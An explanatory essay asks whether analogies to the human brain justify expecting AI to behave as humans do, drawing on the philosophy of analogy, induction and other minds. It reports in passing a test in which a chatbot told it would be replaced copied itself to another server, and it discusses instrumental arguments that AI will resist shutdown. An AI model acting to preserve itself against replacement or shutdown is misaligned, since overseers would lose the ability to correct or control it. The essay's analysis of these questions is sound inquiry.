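# Do analogies to the human brain justify expecting artificial intelligence to behave as humans do?

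## The question and the background it needs

The human brain is the best-studied example of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), it was also the only known example, so people predicting what an advanced AI would be like tended to start from what humans are like.

One example is the prediction that AI will want to survive. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, lectured at the Royal Institution in London. He described a test in which researchers told a chatbot that they would replace it, and it copied itself to another server. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that he concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The article disputes his account of the test, because the researchers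 had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. The remark can still be treated as a prediction about very intelligent AI in general, which raises the question of what would support it.

An AI's likeness to people might be a reason to expect it to behave as they do. For example, one might argue that people are intelligent and want to survive, so a very intelligent AI, which would resemble them in being intelligent, would probably want to survive too. This is an analogical argument, which concludes that two things are alike in a further respect because they are alike in known ones. The human mind is the source, the familiar thing the argument starts from, and the AI system is the target, the thing the conclusion is about.

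Hinton's own reason is different. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. This reasoning doesn't rely on any likeness to humans. It is usually called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because those help with almost anything. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, lists it among the replies to people who dismiss talk of AI drives as anthropomorphism. The argument is no evidence that AI resembles people, and someone who rejects every comparison between the two still has to answer it.

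Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the subgoal argument misdescribes intelligence, because a person you send for coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources. She too reasons from human behaviour, but to the opposite conclusion. Her example counts against a claim about *any* intelligent agent, though mainly against the extreme version of it, since a person fetching coffee still looks before crossing the road. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that a system would care about surviving only if it had the organisation of a living body, with parts that depend on one another and can fail.

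### Three inferences from the brain

People draw at least three conclusions from the brain, and the three need very different amounts of evidence.

The possibility inference is that AI with general intelligence can be built. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). One example is enough, because if a physical object already does something, no law of nature forbids it. The inference also assumes that some other material can do the same job. Hassabis supports this assumption by treating the brain as an approximate Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable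 standards, which would mean the brain is no longer the only example.

The design inference is that brains suggest how to build AI. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that he studied neuroscience partly as "inspiration for algorithmic ideas" (McDowell, 2026). One successful case is the convolutional network, a type of image-recognition program. Etter (2025) explains in *The brain as a blueprint* that it borrows from the visual system the idea of a hierarchy in which each stage picks out particular features. Etter also notes a long history of failed attempts to carry ideas over from neuroscience. Those failures barely weaken the design inference, because engineers can test an idea and drop it if it fails.

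The behaviour inference is that AI will act as humans do because it is similar to them. Someone who says of AIs, "They want to survive like we do," is making this inference if their reason is that similarity.

Someone can consistently accept the possibility and design inferences without accepting the behaviour inference. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in 2019 that AI would have no urge to take over the world. Even in their worst case, a war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, humans command the robots. An existence proof shows that at least one arrangement of matter yields general intelligence, but not what else other arrangements share with it. An engineer who copies the layered structure of the visual system does not also copy hunger or the fear of heights. The behaviour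 inference needs a further premise, that whatever produces the behaviour in people is also present in the AI, or that something else in the AI produces the same result.

### What "behaving as humans do" could mean

Even if someone infers from the brain analogy that AI will behave as humans do, it is unclear what they have predicted. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which approaches the question through video games, describes human-like behaviour as "a fragmented landscape of patterns" without clear boundaries. When predicting AI behaviour, it helps to separate abilities, errors, ways of reasoning, and motives or emotions, because a system can match people on one of these and differ on another.

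Abilities are what a system can do. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, remark that a pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic but has no general intelligence. Abilities are also harder to measure than one might think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why by using a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. For example, the false-belief test checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A language model may be unable to answer in the required format and still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one, so a researcher who looks only at the answer will miss the capacity. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this kind of mistake anthropocentric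 bias. Its opposite is anthropomorphism, reading human tendencies too freely into what a system does.

The errors AI systems make are evidence both for and against expecting them to behave as humans do. Language models with strong mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites these as mistakes that are not very human-like, but it also describes AI assistants making the sorts of mistakes that frustrated or panicked people make. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

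A way of reasoning is the process that produces an answer. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf imagine a network that has learned a general method of addition which no human uses. They would credit it with real competence, since the method works on new sums. The difference in method still matters for predicting behaviour, because two methods can agree on every familiar case and diverge on an unfamiliar one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point in a comment at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence, so knowing that an answer came from a human brain is evidence about how it was produced, and the same answer from a machine does not support the same conclusion.

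Motives and emotions are the most contested of the four. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful material and joy after finishing a hard piece of debugging. The researchers know of nothing in the training that would directly reward this. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that training with rewards gives a model no intrinsic goals and only adjusts its statistical tendencies. Both could be right, since Marks and colleagues describe what the models output, while the 2025 paper makes a claim about what produces that output. I think whether a goal is intrinsic is of secondary importance for predicting behavior.

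 What matters more is whether the system steers towards the same outcome across many different situations.

The prediction about survival concerns motives, which are hard to infer from behaviour. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* points out that some behaviour is both human-like and rational. An AI might resist being switched off because it dreads the end or because it could not then finish its task, and the resistance would look the same. The two motives would lead to different behaviour only where being switched off *helps* with the task, since an AI that cares only about the task would then accept it. A single report of resistance is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI resembles a person.

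### What a neural network shares with a brain

Nearly all the AI systems in this debate are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. The idea came from the brain. According to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), researchers in the 1940s began to work out the mathematics of neurons and of synapses, the junctions between them. Donald Hebb then proposed that learning happens because connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons work together. Researchers later simulated such networks on computers, with nodes in place of neurons and adjustable connections in place of synapses.

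Each unit does very little. It takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength (the "weight") of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is a function whose graph is not a straight line. If the graph of f were a straight line, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

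A neural network learns its weights in training rather than having them set by hand. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output, uses backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the network's units as "loosely inspired" by biological neurons and says that in a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, while large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable values. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do, since they learn their own strategies in training.

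These networks differ from the brain in many ways. Etter explains that some neurons excite their neighbours and others inhibit them, and that the inhibitory cells come in hundreds of subtypes, whereas the units of an artificial network are mostly interchangeable. Backpropagation is also biologically implausible because it sends error signals backwards using the exact weights of the forward connections, while synapses generally run one way. Nobody yet knows what learning rule the brain uses instead. People also add new knowledge all the time without losing what they already know, but standard networks learn in a separate training phase and have trouble doing this.

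Some of these differences may not matter much. Etter cites work in which networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units trained as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided the inhibition kept the excitatory signals in a standard range. The source of the goals seems most relevant to the survival prediction. Engineers often give a network an explicit objective, while Etter suggests that a living thing's objective "may only be survival". *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) compares evolution to a first round of training that leaves animals with innate threat detection. An artificial network typically starts from random weights, so if it comes to respond to threats, something in its training must account for that.

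### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and current AI assistants are built on such models. Training has two main phases.

In pre-training, developers show the network an enormous body of mostly human writing, and it learns to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?", followed by a worked solution. The model needs some method of multiplication to continue it correctly. They also describe a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what Linda believes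 and what David wants. By learning to predict such text, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, each with traits and goals.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", partly by giving it examples to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward score. With human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. With verifiable rewards, it reflects whether the mathematics is correct or the code works, so a correct result earns the reward whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. Developers call the model an agent once they connect it to tools such as a web browser and let it carry out tasks in many steps.

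Training on human text is a reason to expect some human-like behaviour from an AI, even if its network works nothing like a brain. A model might express fear of being switched off, for example, because its training text is full of people and fictional robots who do. This reason is limited, because networks can also learn without imitating people. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to learn from. Any goal-directedness those systems have did not come from imitating people. How far a present-day assistant resembles its human sources may therefore depend on how much of its behaviour comes from training on human text and how much from reinforcement learning.

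### The two positions

Sceptics of the behaviour inference hold that human motives come from human history rather than from intelligence. Zador and LeCun trace the survival instinct to natural selection, which AI never went through. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Many sceptics add that a single example of general intelligence supports few conclusions about others.

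Defenders hold that the human example is still a useful guide. Some point out that aircraft designers learned something from birds, even though aircraft and birds differ in many ways. Marks and colleagues argue from the training text instead. They grant that the networks are very different from brains, but recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology anyway, because the assistant is something like a character drawn from human writing.

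Some of the evidence for deciding between these positions is conceptual, and concerns the logic of arguing from one case and the range of minds that could exist. The history of flight is a precedent for copying nature. The remaining evidence is experimental or observational: comparisons of networks with brains, psychological tests that researchers have repeated on AI systems, experiments that change how a model is trained, and records of what AI agents have done.

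## What a single example can support

Someone might argue that humans are intelligent and seek status, so an intelligent AI will seek status too. Seeking status means trying to rank high in others' esteem, for example by boasting, competing for titles or refusing to admit a mistake. Like the argument about survival, this is an argument by analogy, which uses known similarities as evidence of another.

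The premises can be true and the conclusion false, as with nearly all reasoning from experience. But good and bad analogical arguments share this form, so we can't use it to judge whether the argument about status is a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inferences.

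A useful start is to sort what people know about the source and the target. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for this in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built her account on them in 1966. The positive analogy consists of the respects in which source and target agree, and the negative analogy of those in which they differ. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, because nobody knows yet. The conclusion of the argument always comes from the neutral analogy. For status, the sorting might look like this:

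| | Humans (source) | An intelligent AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Solve problems in many domains; use language | Solves problems in many domains; uses language |
| Negative analogy | Came about through natural selection; have one body each | Came about through training; can run as many copies |
| Neutral analogy | Seek status; get bored; hold grudges | Unknown |

The number of properties that humans and an AI system share depends on how someone divides up the properties. "Uses language" could be one similarity or a dozen (grammar, jokes, translation and so on), and a person who wants to conclude that AI will behave as humans do will tend to list more of them. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9.

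Greater similarity can even weaken an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But ancient Mars was probably more hospitable to life, because cold hinders it.

Bad analogies are also hard to spot in advance. The philosopher of science John Norton lists several that failed in *The Material Theory of Induction*. In one, physicists reasoned that because sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, light waves must too, and posited the ether. Norton argues that advice to beware of weak analogies would not have helped them, because this one looked strong until new facts came in.

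### What connects intelligence with status

Hesse's main remedy was to require a causal relation, within the source, between the features that source and target share and the feature that the argument carries over. She also required that the target not be known to lack anything essential to that relation. Her example, which Norton quotes, is the argument that since humans live on the Earth, they may live on the moon. The argument is strong if the features that the Earth and the moon share helped cause humans to be present on the Earth, but weak or invalid if the moon's differences from the Earth tend to prevent humans from living there.

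For status, the condition raises the question of whether people seek it because they are intelligent. In one explanation, intelligence is not the cause. Ancestors who ranked higher in their group left more descendants, so people inherited a taste for rank, much as hens inherited the tendency to form a pecking order. In another, intelligence is part of the cause, because anyone who needs help from others and is clever enough to notice that help goes to the well regarded will try to be well regarded. Both explanations may be partly true, and observing more humans does little to distinguish them, because every human has both the intelligence and the ancestry.

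Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal. Someone could defend the argument about status in the same way. However, Franklin said that lightning and the fluid agreed in every particular he could compare, whereas humans and AI systems already differ in many ways. He also wrote, "Let the experiment be made," treating the likeness as a reason to test the idea.

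The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, keeps Hesse's emphasis on the source but allows connections other than causal ones. In his view a good analogical argument starts from a clear account of how the known features of the source are connected with the feature in question. The features that play an essential part in that account are the critical factors. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, then applies two tests:

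- *Overlap*: at least one critical factor has a known counterpart in the target.
- *No critical disanalogy*: no critical factor is known to be missing from the target.

All other differences are irrelevant, however many there are. Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and c − x, the area is x(c − x), and calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2. The critical factors are the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter and the theorem about maximum values. Boxes have a counterpart for each of these, so it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length. Unlike rectangles, boxes have corners where three edges meet, but the proof does not use corners.

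The result of Bartha's tests for status depends on why people seek it. If they seek status because their ancestors competed for it, the critical factors include a long line of ancestors who competed and passed on their inclinations. An AI has no such ancestors, so this is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails. If people seek status because they need help from others, the critical factors are having goals, depending on others and being able to influence what they think. An AI agent that works with people or other agents may have all of these, so the argument passes.

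A defender could also dispute the first result. Developers reward a language model for answers that people prefer, which might correspond to the social competition that shaped human ancestors. Bartha's tests do not settle whether it does. He says that judgments about what corresponds to what depend on context, and he imagines an advocate defending them against a polite but moderately sceptical critic.

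Even an argument that passes supports only a modest conclusion. Bartha calls the conclusion "prima facie plausible", meaning that it is a serious possibility and worth investigating, not that it is more likely than not. People who argue about AI can easily confuse the two, since "we should take seriously that an AI might seek status" and "an AI will probably seek status" both sound like endorsements of the analogy. If an argument fails, this use of the human example gives no reason to expect AI to seek status, but the failure does not show that AI will be indifferent to it.

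### Norton's objection to general tests

Norton thinks the search for general tests of analogical inference is a mistake. In his view, a fact that covers both the source and the target justifies the inference. He calls this the fact of analogy, and he thinks we should assess the inference by investigating it.

John Norton's main example in *The Material Theory of Induction* is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then merged with the lit part. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks before it reaches the plains around them, so Galileo concluded that the points were peaks. He calculated from their distance ahead of the edge that the highest was about four miles tall.

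Norton argues that the Earth hardly matters to this inference, though it looks like an inference from the Earth to the moon. The relevant fact is that the patterns on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of light. Galileo could equally have thought of a person turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose catches the light first. Once he accepted that the patterns were shadows, he needed only geometry to reach his conclusion.

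For status, the corresponding fact might be that any agent that depends on the good opinion of others will try to improve that opinion. Someone with good evidence for this would only need to check whether a given AI depends on the good opinion of others. Humans would have no special role in the argument, although people might have discovered the fact by studying them. Norton would say that without such a fact, the inference from humans to AI is unjustified, however many similarities they share.

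Norton's approach also allows an analogy to hold in some conditions and fail in others. Engineers use the Reynolds analogy to estimate how fast a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls. They infer this from friction, which is easier to measure, using the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Measurements showed that the analogy fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and is a rather poor approximation for turbulent gases. Similarly, a comparison with humans might hold for an AI in conversation and fail for the same AI working alone on a long task.

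Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but he objects that Norton's account rules out many reasonable arguments. Often nobody knows the fact of analogy at the start, and the point of the analogy is to help find it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might give off light at particular frequencies the way a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea was wrong, and the physicists had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, but Bartha thinks it was plausible enough to be worth pursuing.

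Bartha's and Norton's standards suit different questions, so this disagreement matters less for the behaviour inference than it might seem. Bartha's standard is the right one for deciding whether to test AI systems for status-seeking, and the human example may well meet it. Expecting status-seeking before any test requires something closer to Norton's standard, because an expectation needs a reason to think that what holds for humans also holds for the AI.

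### Why one instance is sometimes enough

None of this explains how many examples an inference needs. In 1843 Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule, while at other times a huge number of instances with no known exception hardly helps. David Hume had made a similar point a century earlier, noting that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same even though they look as alike as anything can.

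Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argue in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that how much a single example can support depends largely on uniformity, the degree to which members of a kind share a property. If one sample of a chemical element conducts electricity, all samples should, because elements are uniform in that respect, but if one animal is blue, others of its species may not be, because color can vary within a species.

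The researchers tested whether people reason in this way. They asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known island in the Pacific. The students read about three unfamiliar things:

- a rare element called floridium, which burned with a green flame and conducted electricity
- a bird called the shreeble, which was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree
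- a man from the Barratos tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese

Some students read about one sample of each, others about three, and others about twenty. When there were three or twenty samples, all of them had the property. The students then estimated what percentage of all such things on the island would have it.

The most common estimate was 100 per cent for floridium's flame and conductivity after a single sample, and for the tribe's skin colour after one brown-skinned tribesman. Students were more cautious about the tribe's weight and the birds' colour and nests. Even twenty cases of these properties led to significantly lower estimates than one case of floridium or skin colour.

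The reasons students gave fit this explanation. For conductivity, 31 of the 46 said floridium would be uniform, and their average estimate across the three sample sizes was 98 per cent. For obesity, 31 said the tribe would vary, and their average was 53 per cent. The five who expected the tribe to be uniform in weight gave an average of 79 per cent. Sample size clearly affected the estimates for obesity, but its effect on the estimates for the birds' colour was not statistically significant.

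The tribesman is the most useful of these cases for thinking about AI, because the same man was good evidence about his tribe's skin colour and poor evidence about its weight. How much we can learn from one example therefore depends on the property as well as on the kind of thing, so we may learn more from humans about some properties of other intelligent beings than about others. Perhaps every general intelligence must have some way to store what it has learned, in which case one example would be enough, but it would not follow that every general intelligence seeks status as humans do.

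The experiment shows how people generalise, but they can be wrong about how uniform a kind is. George Quattrone and Edward Jones found in 1980 that students at Princeton and Rutgers generalised more readily from one student's choice, such as rock over classical music, when they thought the student attended the other university. They suggested that people know how much members of their own group differ and can more easily imagine that outsiders are all alike. Nisbett and colleagues found a difference of similar size between Michigan and Ohio State, though it was only marginally significant in their smaller sample. If unfamiliarity makes a group seem uniform, people may overestimate how alike intelligent beings are, since they have never met most of the possible kinds.

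### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether kinds of general intelligence are alike. Let w be the probability that either all kinds have or all kinds lack a trait such as status-seeking, with the two cases equally likely before we observe any of them. Otherwise, each kind has the trait independently with probability 1/2. Given that humans have the trait, what is the probability that the next kind has it?

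If all kinds agree, the next kind certainly has it. If they are independent, the chance is 1/2. So the overall chance is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/2 = 1/2 + w/2

This probability is 0.95 if w is 0.9, and 0.55 if w is 0.1. Someone who thinks minds are uniform would therefore be right to treat the human example as nearly decisive, and someone who thinks they vary would be right to treat it as barely better than a coin toss.

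The human example cannot settle their disagreement either. Before anyone looked, the chance that humans would have the trait was 1/2 whether or not all kinds agree, so finding that they have it favours neither hypothesis and leaves w unchanged. Any view about w needs other support, such as the arguments of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andrej Karpathy that the range of possible minds is very large.

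A second kind of intelligence would change w. If all kinds agree, it is certain to share the trait, and if they are independent, it has a chance of 1/2. By Bayes' theorem, a second kind that shares the trait raises w to

w / (w + (1 − w)/2) = 2w/(1 + w)

If a second kind lacks the trait, w becomes zero because the kinds are not all alike in that respect. The table shows the resulting chance that another kind has the trait.

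| Starting w | After humans alone | After a second kind with the trait | After a second kind without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

A sceptic who starts with w at 0.1 would need to see seven more kinds, all with the trait, before w rose above 0.9. A single exception would change a believer's mind at once, though this is partly because of the all-or-nothing assumption. If w stood for "nearly all kinds agree", one exception would lower it less. Animals could be counted as further kinds only with some caution, because they share ancestors with humans and so are not independent examples.

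The calculation also assumes that the trait starts out as likely as not. If it is instead unusual, and a kind picked at random would have it with probability q, then the chance that the next kind has it, given that humans do, is w + (1 − w)q. With q at 0.01 and w at 0.1, the human example raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. An increase this large supports those who take the human example seriously, although the next kind would still probably lack the trait.

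The assumption that the kinds don't influence one another fits present-day AI least well, because language models learn from human writing. A model that boasts may have learned to do so from people, so its boasting should raise w by less than the formula gives.

### The argument from one's own mind

Nearly everyone accepts that other people have minds, yet this conclusion seems to rest on a single example, because each person is directly aware of only their own mind. Mill argued that other people have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings, so they have feelings too. If this inference is acceptable, someone who expects AI to behave as humans do could ask why the inference from humans to AI is not.

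Many philosophers have found the inference suspicious. In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked, "how can I generalize the one case so irresponsibly?" He was criticizing the idea that people know what the word "pain" means only from their own case. He imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could go on using the word even if the boxes contained different things, or nothing. His complaint was therefore about meaning as well as weak evidence. The complaint about meaning bears less on status, since others can see people boast and compete for titles, but the one about evidence still applies.

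*Analogies and Other Minds* argues that people cannot get around the problem of having a single example by pointing out that they have observed their own minds many times, in all sorts of situations. More observations of one mind do not show whether it is representative. The same holds for humans and AI. The billions of people who have lived count as one kind of general intelligence in the calculation above, because they all belong to one species, though they do tell us a great deal about how much humans vary.

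A better reply appeals to how people are built. The philosophers Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson argued in 1972 that one case is enough if it can establish a causal link. Hyslop later developed this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*. In his version, I find that states of my body cause my mental states. Other people have bodies in similar states, and like causes have like effects, so they have similar mental states. This argument relies on other people being made the same way I am. In the worked example, shared construction is therefore a reason to set w high.

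Hyslop warned against arguing in the opposite direction, from similar behaviour to similar mental states. That would assume that similar effects have similar causes, which is not always true. For example, a clock with a spring and one with a battery can show the same time.

This is why the reply is weaker for an AI. People share a body plan, a kind of brain and a long evolutionary history, none of which an AI shares with them, although its network is loosely modelled on neurons. Its most obvious similarity to people is its output, and inferring human motives from human-sounding output assumes that similar effects have similar causes. The reply would regain some force if researchers found that the network produces its behaviour in much the same way as a brain does.

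Some philosophers avoid the problem of the single case by arguing that minds are the best explanation of how other people behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2005 entry on other minds, compares this to the inferences scientists make about things they cannot observe. The argument works well for people partly because the alternatives are far-fetched, such as the idea that God moves everyone else like puppets. When a language model complains about being undervalued, it may want recognition, but it is also plausible that it is continuing a pattern it learned from people who wanted recognition.

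The study of AI also has an advantage, because researchers can test whether an AI seeks status, while nobody can check directly whether another person has a mind. Researchers could, for example, give an AI a task that it will do better if it lets another agent take the credit, and see whether it gives up the credit.

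## How varied minds could be

The human mind is strong evidence about AI only in the ways that different kinds of intelligence are alike. Nobody can survey the kinds that could exist, so people argue from the processes that produce minds and from the few minds we can study.

The idea of a "space of possible minds" goes back at least to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Each point in this space is a mind that could exist, and similar minds are close together. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. Infinitely many minds could still be alike in the respects people care about, just as the angles of every flat triangle add up to 180 degrees even though there are infinitely many such triangles.

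### Surface likeness and mechanism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, criticized analogies to the brain in several 2008 essays. At the time, he was objecting to optimism about building AI. People would describe their programs as highly parallel neural networks, just like the human brain, and expect them to be intelligent for that reason.

He compares them to an alchemist who puts a lemon glaze on a lump of lead because lemons and gold are both yellow. The lead stays lead because being yellow isn't what makes something gold. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* he uses the example of an abacus. The solder beads on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, and both devices can add. But the chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, and it would work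 just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus.

Yudkowsky concludes that a good explanation of why a machine will work should not need to mention the thing it resembles. Suppose someone claims that a computer will be as intelligent as a person once it performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, because the brain does about that many. He would ask them to explain, without referring to humans, what they expect the machine to do and why that much computing power would make it do so. The Wright brothers may have learned from birds, but they could have explained how their wings worked to someone who had never seen a bird, by saying that wings push air downwards.

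He also suggests testing arguments that sound fairly good by asking how shocked you could justifiably be if the conclusion turned out to be false. Astronomers have tracked the planets for centuries and have an extremely well confirmed theory of their motion, so they could justifiably be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars. Someone who expects house prices to rise next year because they have not fallen for twenty years would not be justified in being shocked if they fell. The argument that AI will seek status looks more like the one about house prices. If a very capable AI cared nothing for its reputation, few people could claim that this broke a law they had good reason to believe.

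An argument that fails this test can still give us some reason to believe its conclusion. Twenty years of rising prices, for example, are some reason to expect another rise. The test is for whether we should be nearly certain, so someone can think AI will probably seek status and still admit that they would not be shocked to be wrong.

Yudkowsky argues that a single internal difference between two systems can destroy the strength of an analogy between them. Two deterministic computations with the same rules and the same data must give the same output, but if one bit of the input differs, the outputs may have nothing in common.

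A small difference between two systems can make them behave very differently, but often it doesn't. Changing one bit of the key to an encrypted message makes it decrypt to gibberish, while nobody will notice a one-bit change to an uncompressed photograph. A difference removes the guarantee that two systems will behave alike, but how much evidence the analogy still provides depends on the system. People lose neurons all the time and keep the same character, yet a small brain injury in the wrong place can change someone's personality. Bartha's rule from the previous section handles these cases better than counting every difference against an analogy, because it counts only differences that affect whatever produces the trait.

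Yudkowsky accepts some analogies. If a fallen log got you across one river, another log may well get you across the next. He thinks analogies become less reliable as things get more complicated, but that they work well in mathematics because mathematicians can prove what the analogy suggested. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he grants that some resemblances are reliable but says that by the time we can rely on them, we usually have some idea of why they hold, which is close to Norton's position.

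The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment on the essay that a similarity can seem superficial to one person and structural to another who understands the right abstractions. This is a difficulty in the case of AI because people disagree about whether brains and neural networks share something deep, whereas everyone agrees that alchemists were wrong about yellow.

### What Yudkowsky claimed about neural networks

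In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky wrote that the units of a neural network resemble neurons "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot", and that earthworms have neurons too. He compared expecting a neural network to think to building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. He made an exception for a network that resembled human brains as closely as they resemble one another. The essays are easy to read as a prediction that neural networks, which later succeeded, would fail.

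Taken literally, this means only that a likeness to the brain is no reason to expect intelligence. It leaves open whether neural networks could be intelligent for some other reason. Yudkowsky also complained that people were still marketing neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years without real AI, though he said he drew no particular conclusion from the thirty years. But his tone was dismissive, and a reader in 2008 would probably have come away expecting little from neural networks.

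Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, quotes the passage in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) as an example of a cynic misjudging deep learning, though he acknowledges that Yudkowsky was, more precisely, dismissing a brain-based argument for its success. I think the passage goes wrong in its exception. Near-identity with human brains might be a fair standard for inferring intelligence from likeness alone, but it is far too strict as a condition for being intelligent, as current language models show.

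People who bet on neural networks because brains are made of neurons did better than people who ignored them, which is some evidence for the design inference. How strong that evidence is depends on why the networks succeeded. Perhaps the layered, brain-like structure was essential, or perhaps the networks succeeded because of the quantity of data and computing power, and some quite different learning program would have done as well with them. Under either explanation, the success is little evidence about whether AI will have human motives.

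### The warning about having one example

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways* warns that people who know one example of how something works easily imagine that it must always work that way. Someone who had seen birds but no aircraft might think every flying machine must flap, and someone who had seen only human arms might expect a robot arm to bleed.

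Their most detailed example is the speed of neurons. After firing, a neuron has to move millions of potassium ions through its membrane before it can fire again, which takes about a millisecond. Transistors can switch at 800 gigahertz, about 800 million times faster. A person who knew only brains might wrongly suppose that any small computing element needs this recovery time, and might even argue that evolution would have built faster ones if they were possible.

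Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that you can still learn something about aerodynamics from a bird, and about joints and leverage from a human arm. Some features of the familiar example carry over because the task requires them, as lifting requires leverage. Others, such as blood, are only part of how animals do the task. Status-seeking may be like leverage, if it comes from needing other people's help, or like blood, if it is left over from competition among apes.

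The comparison with arms and transistors can't settle whether AIs are like humans, because engineers know how robot arms and transistors work. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody knows how modern AIs work inside. They think this is why people so readily assume that AIs are like humans, but it also makes it hard to show that AIs are unlike humans.

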